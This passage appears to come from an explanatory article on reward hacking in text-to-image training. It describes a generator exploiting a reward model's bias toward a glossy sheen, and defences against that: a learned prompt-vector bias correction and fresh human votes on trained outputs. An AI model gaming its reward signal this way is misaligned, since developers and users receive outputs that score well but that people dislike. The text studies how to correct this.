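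Another approach is to correct a bias in the score. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for a glossy image. Their method learns a similar adjustment to the prompt's vector, rather than relying on a chosen word, and then trains the generator on the adjusted score. The HPSv2.1 score rose less, to 0.343, but the measured range of styles reached 0.253, above the original generator's 0.179, and GenEval accuracy was 63.6%. Chen and colleagues designed both the method and the variety benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

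### Fresh votes on the trained generator's images

Unlike these defences, new votes can give the reward model evidence that people dislike the images it overrates. In the worked example, 1% of images have the sheen before training, so few of the original votes involve it. After training with a weak penalty, almost every image has it. Annotators could then compare these images with the original generator's, and their votes would show whether people prefer images with the sheen. Votes against the sheen would have a strong effect on the reward model, because the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is largest when a vote contradicts a confident prediction.

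The developers would have to repeat this as training continues, since the generator may exploit another error once the first is corrected. They would also need to compare images from different stages of training, because if both images in every pair have the sheen, its effect cancels out and can't be measured from the votes.

*HPSv3++* partly addresses this problem. It reports that the spread of HPSv3's scores within a group of images fell from 1.07 to 0.82 as a generator trained, and that training on the new score consistently improved GenEval results for several generators. But the images it used from generators in training had no human votes, so the reward model still had no direct evidence of which changes people disliked.
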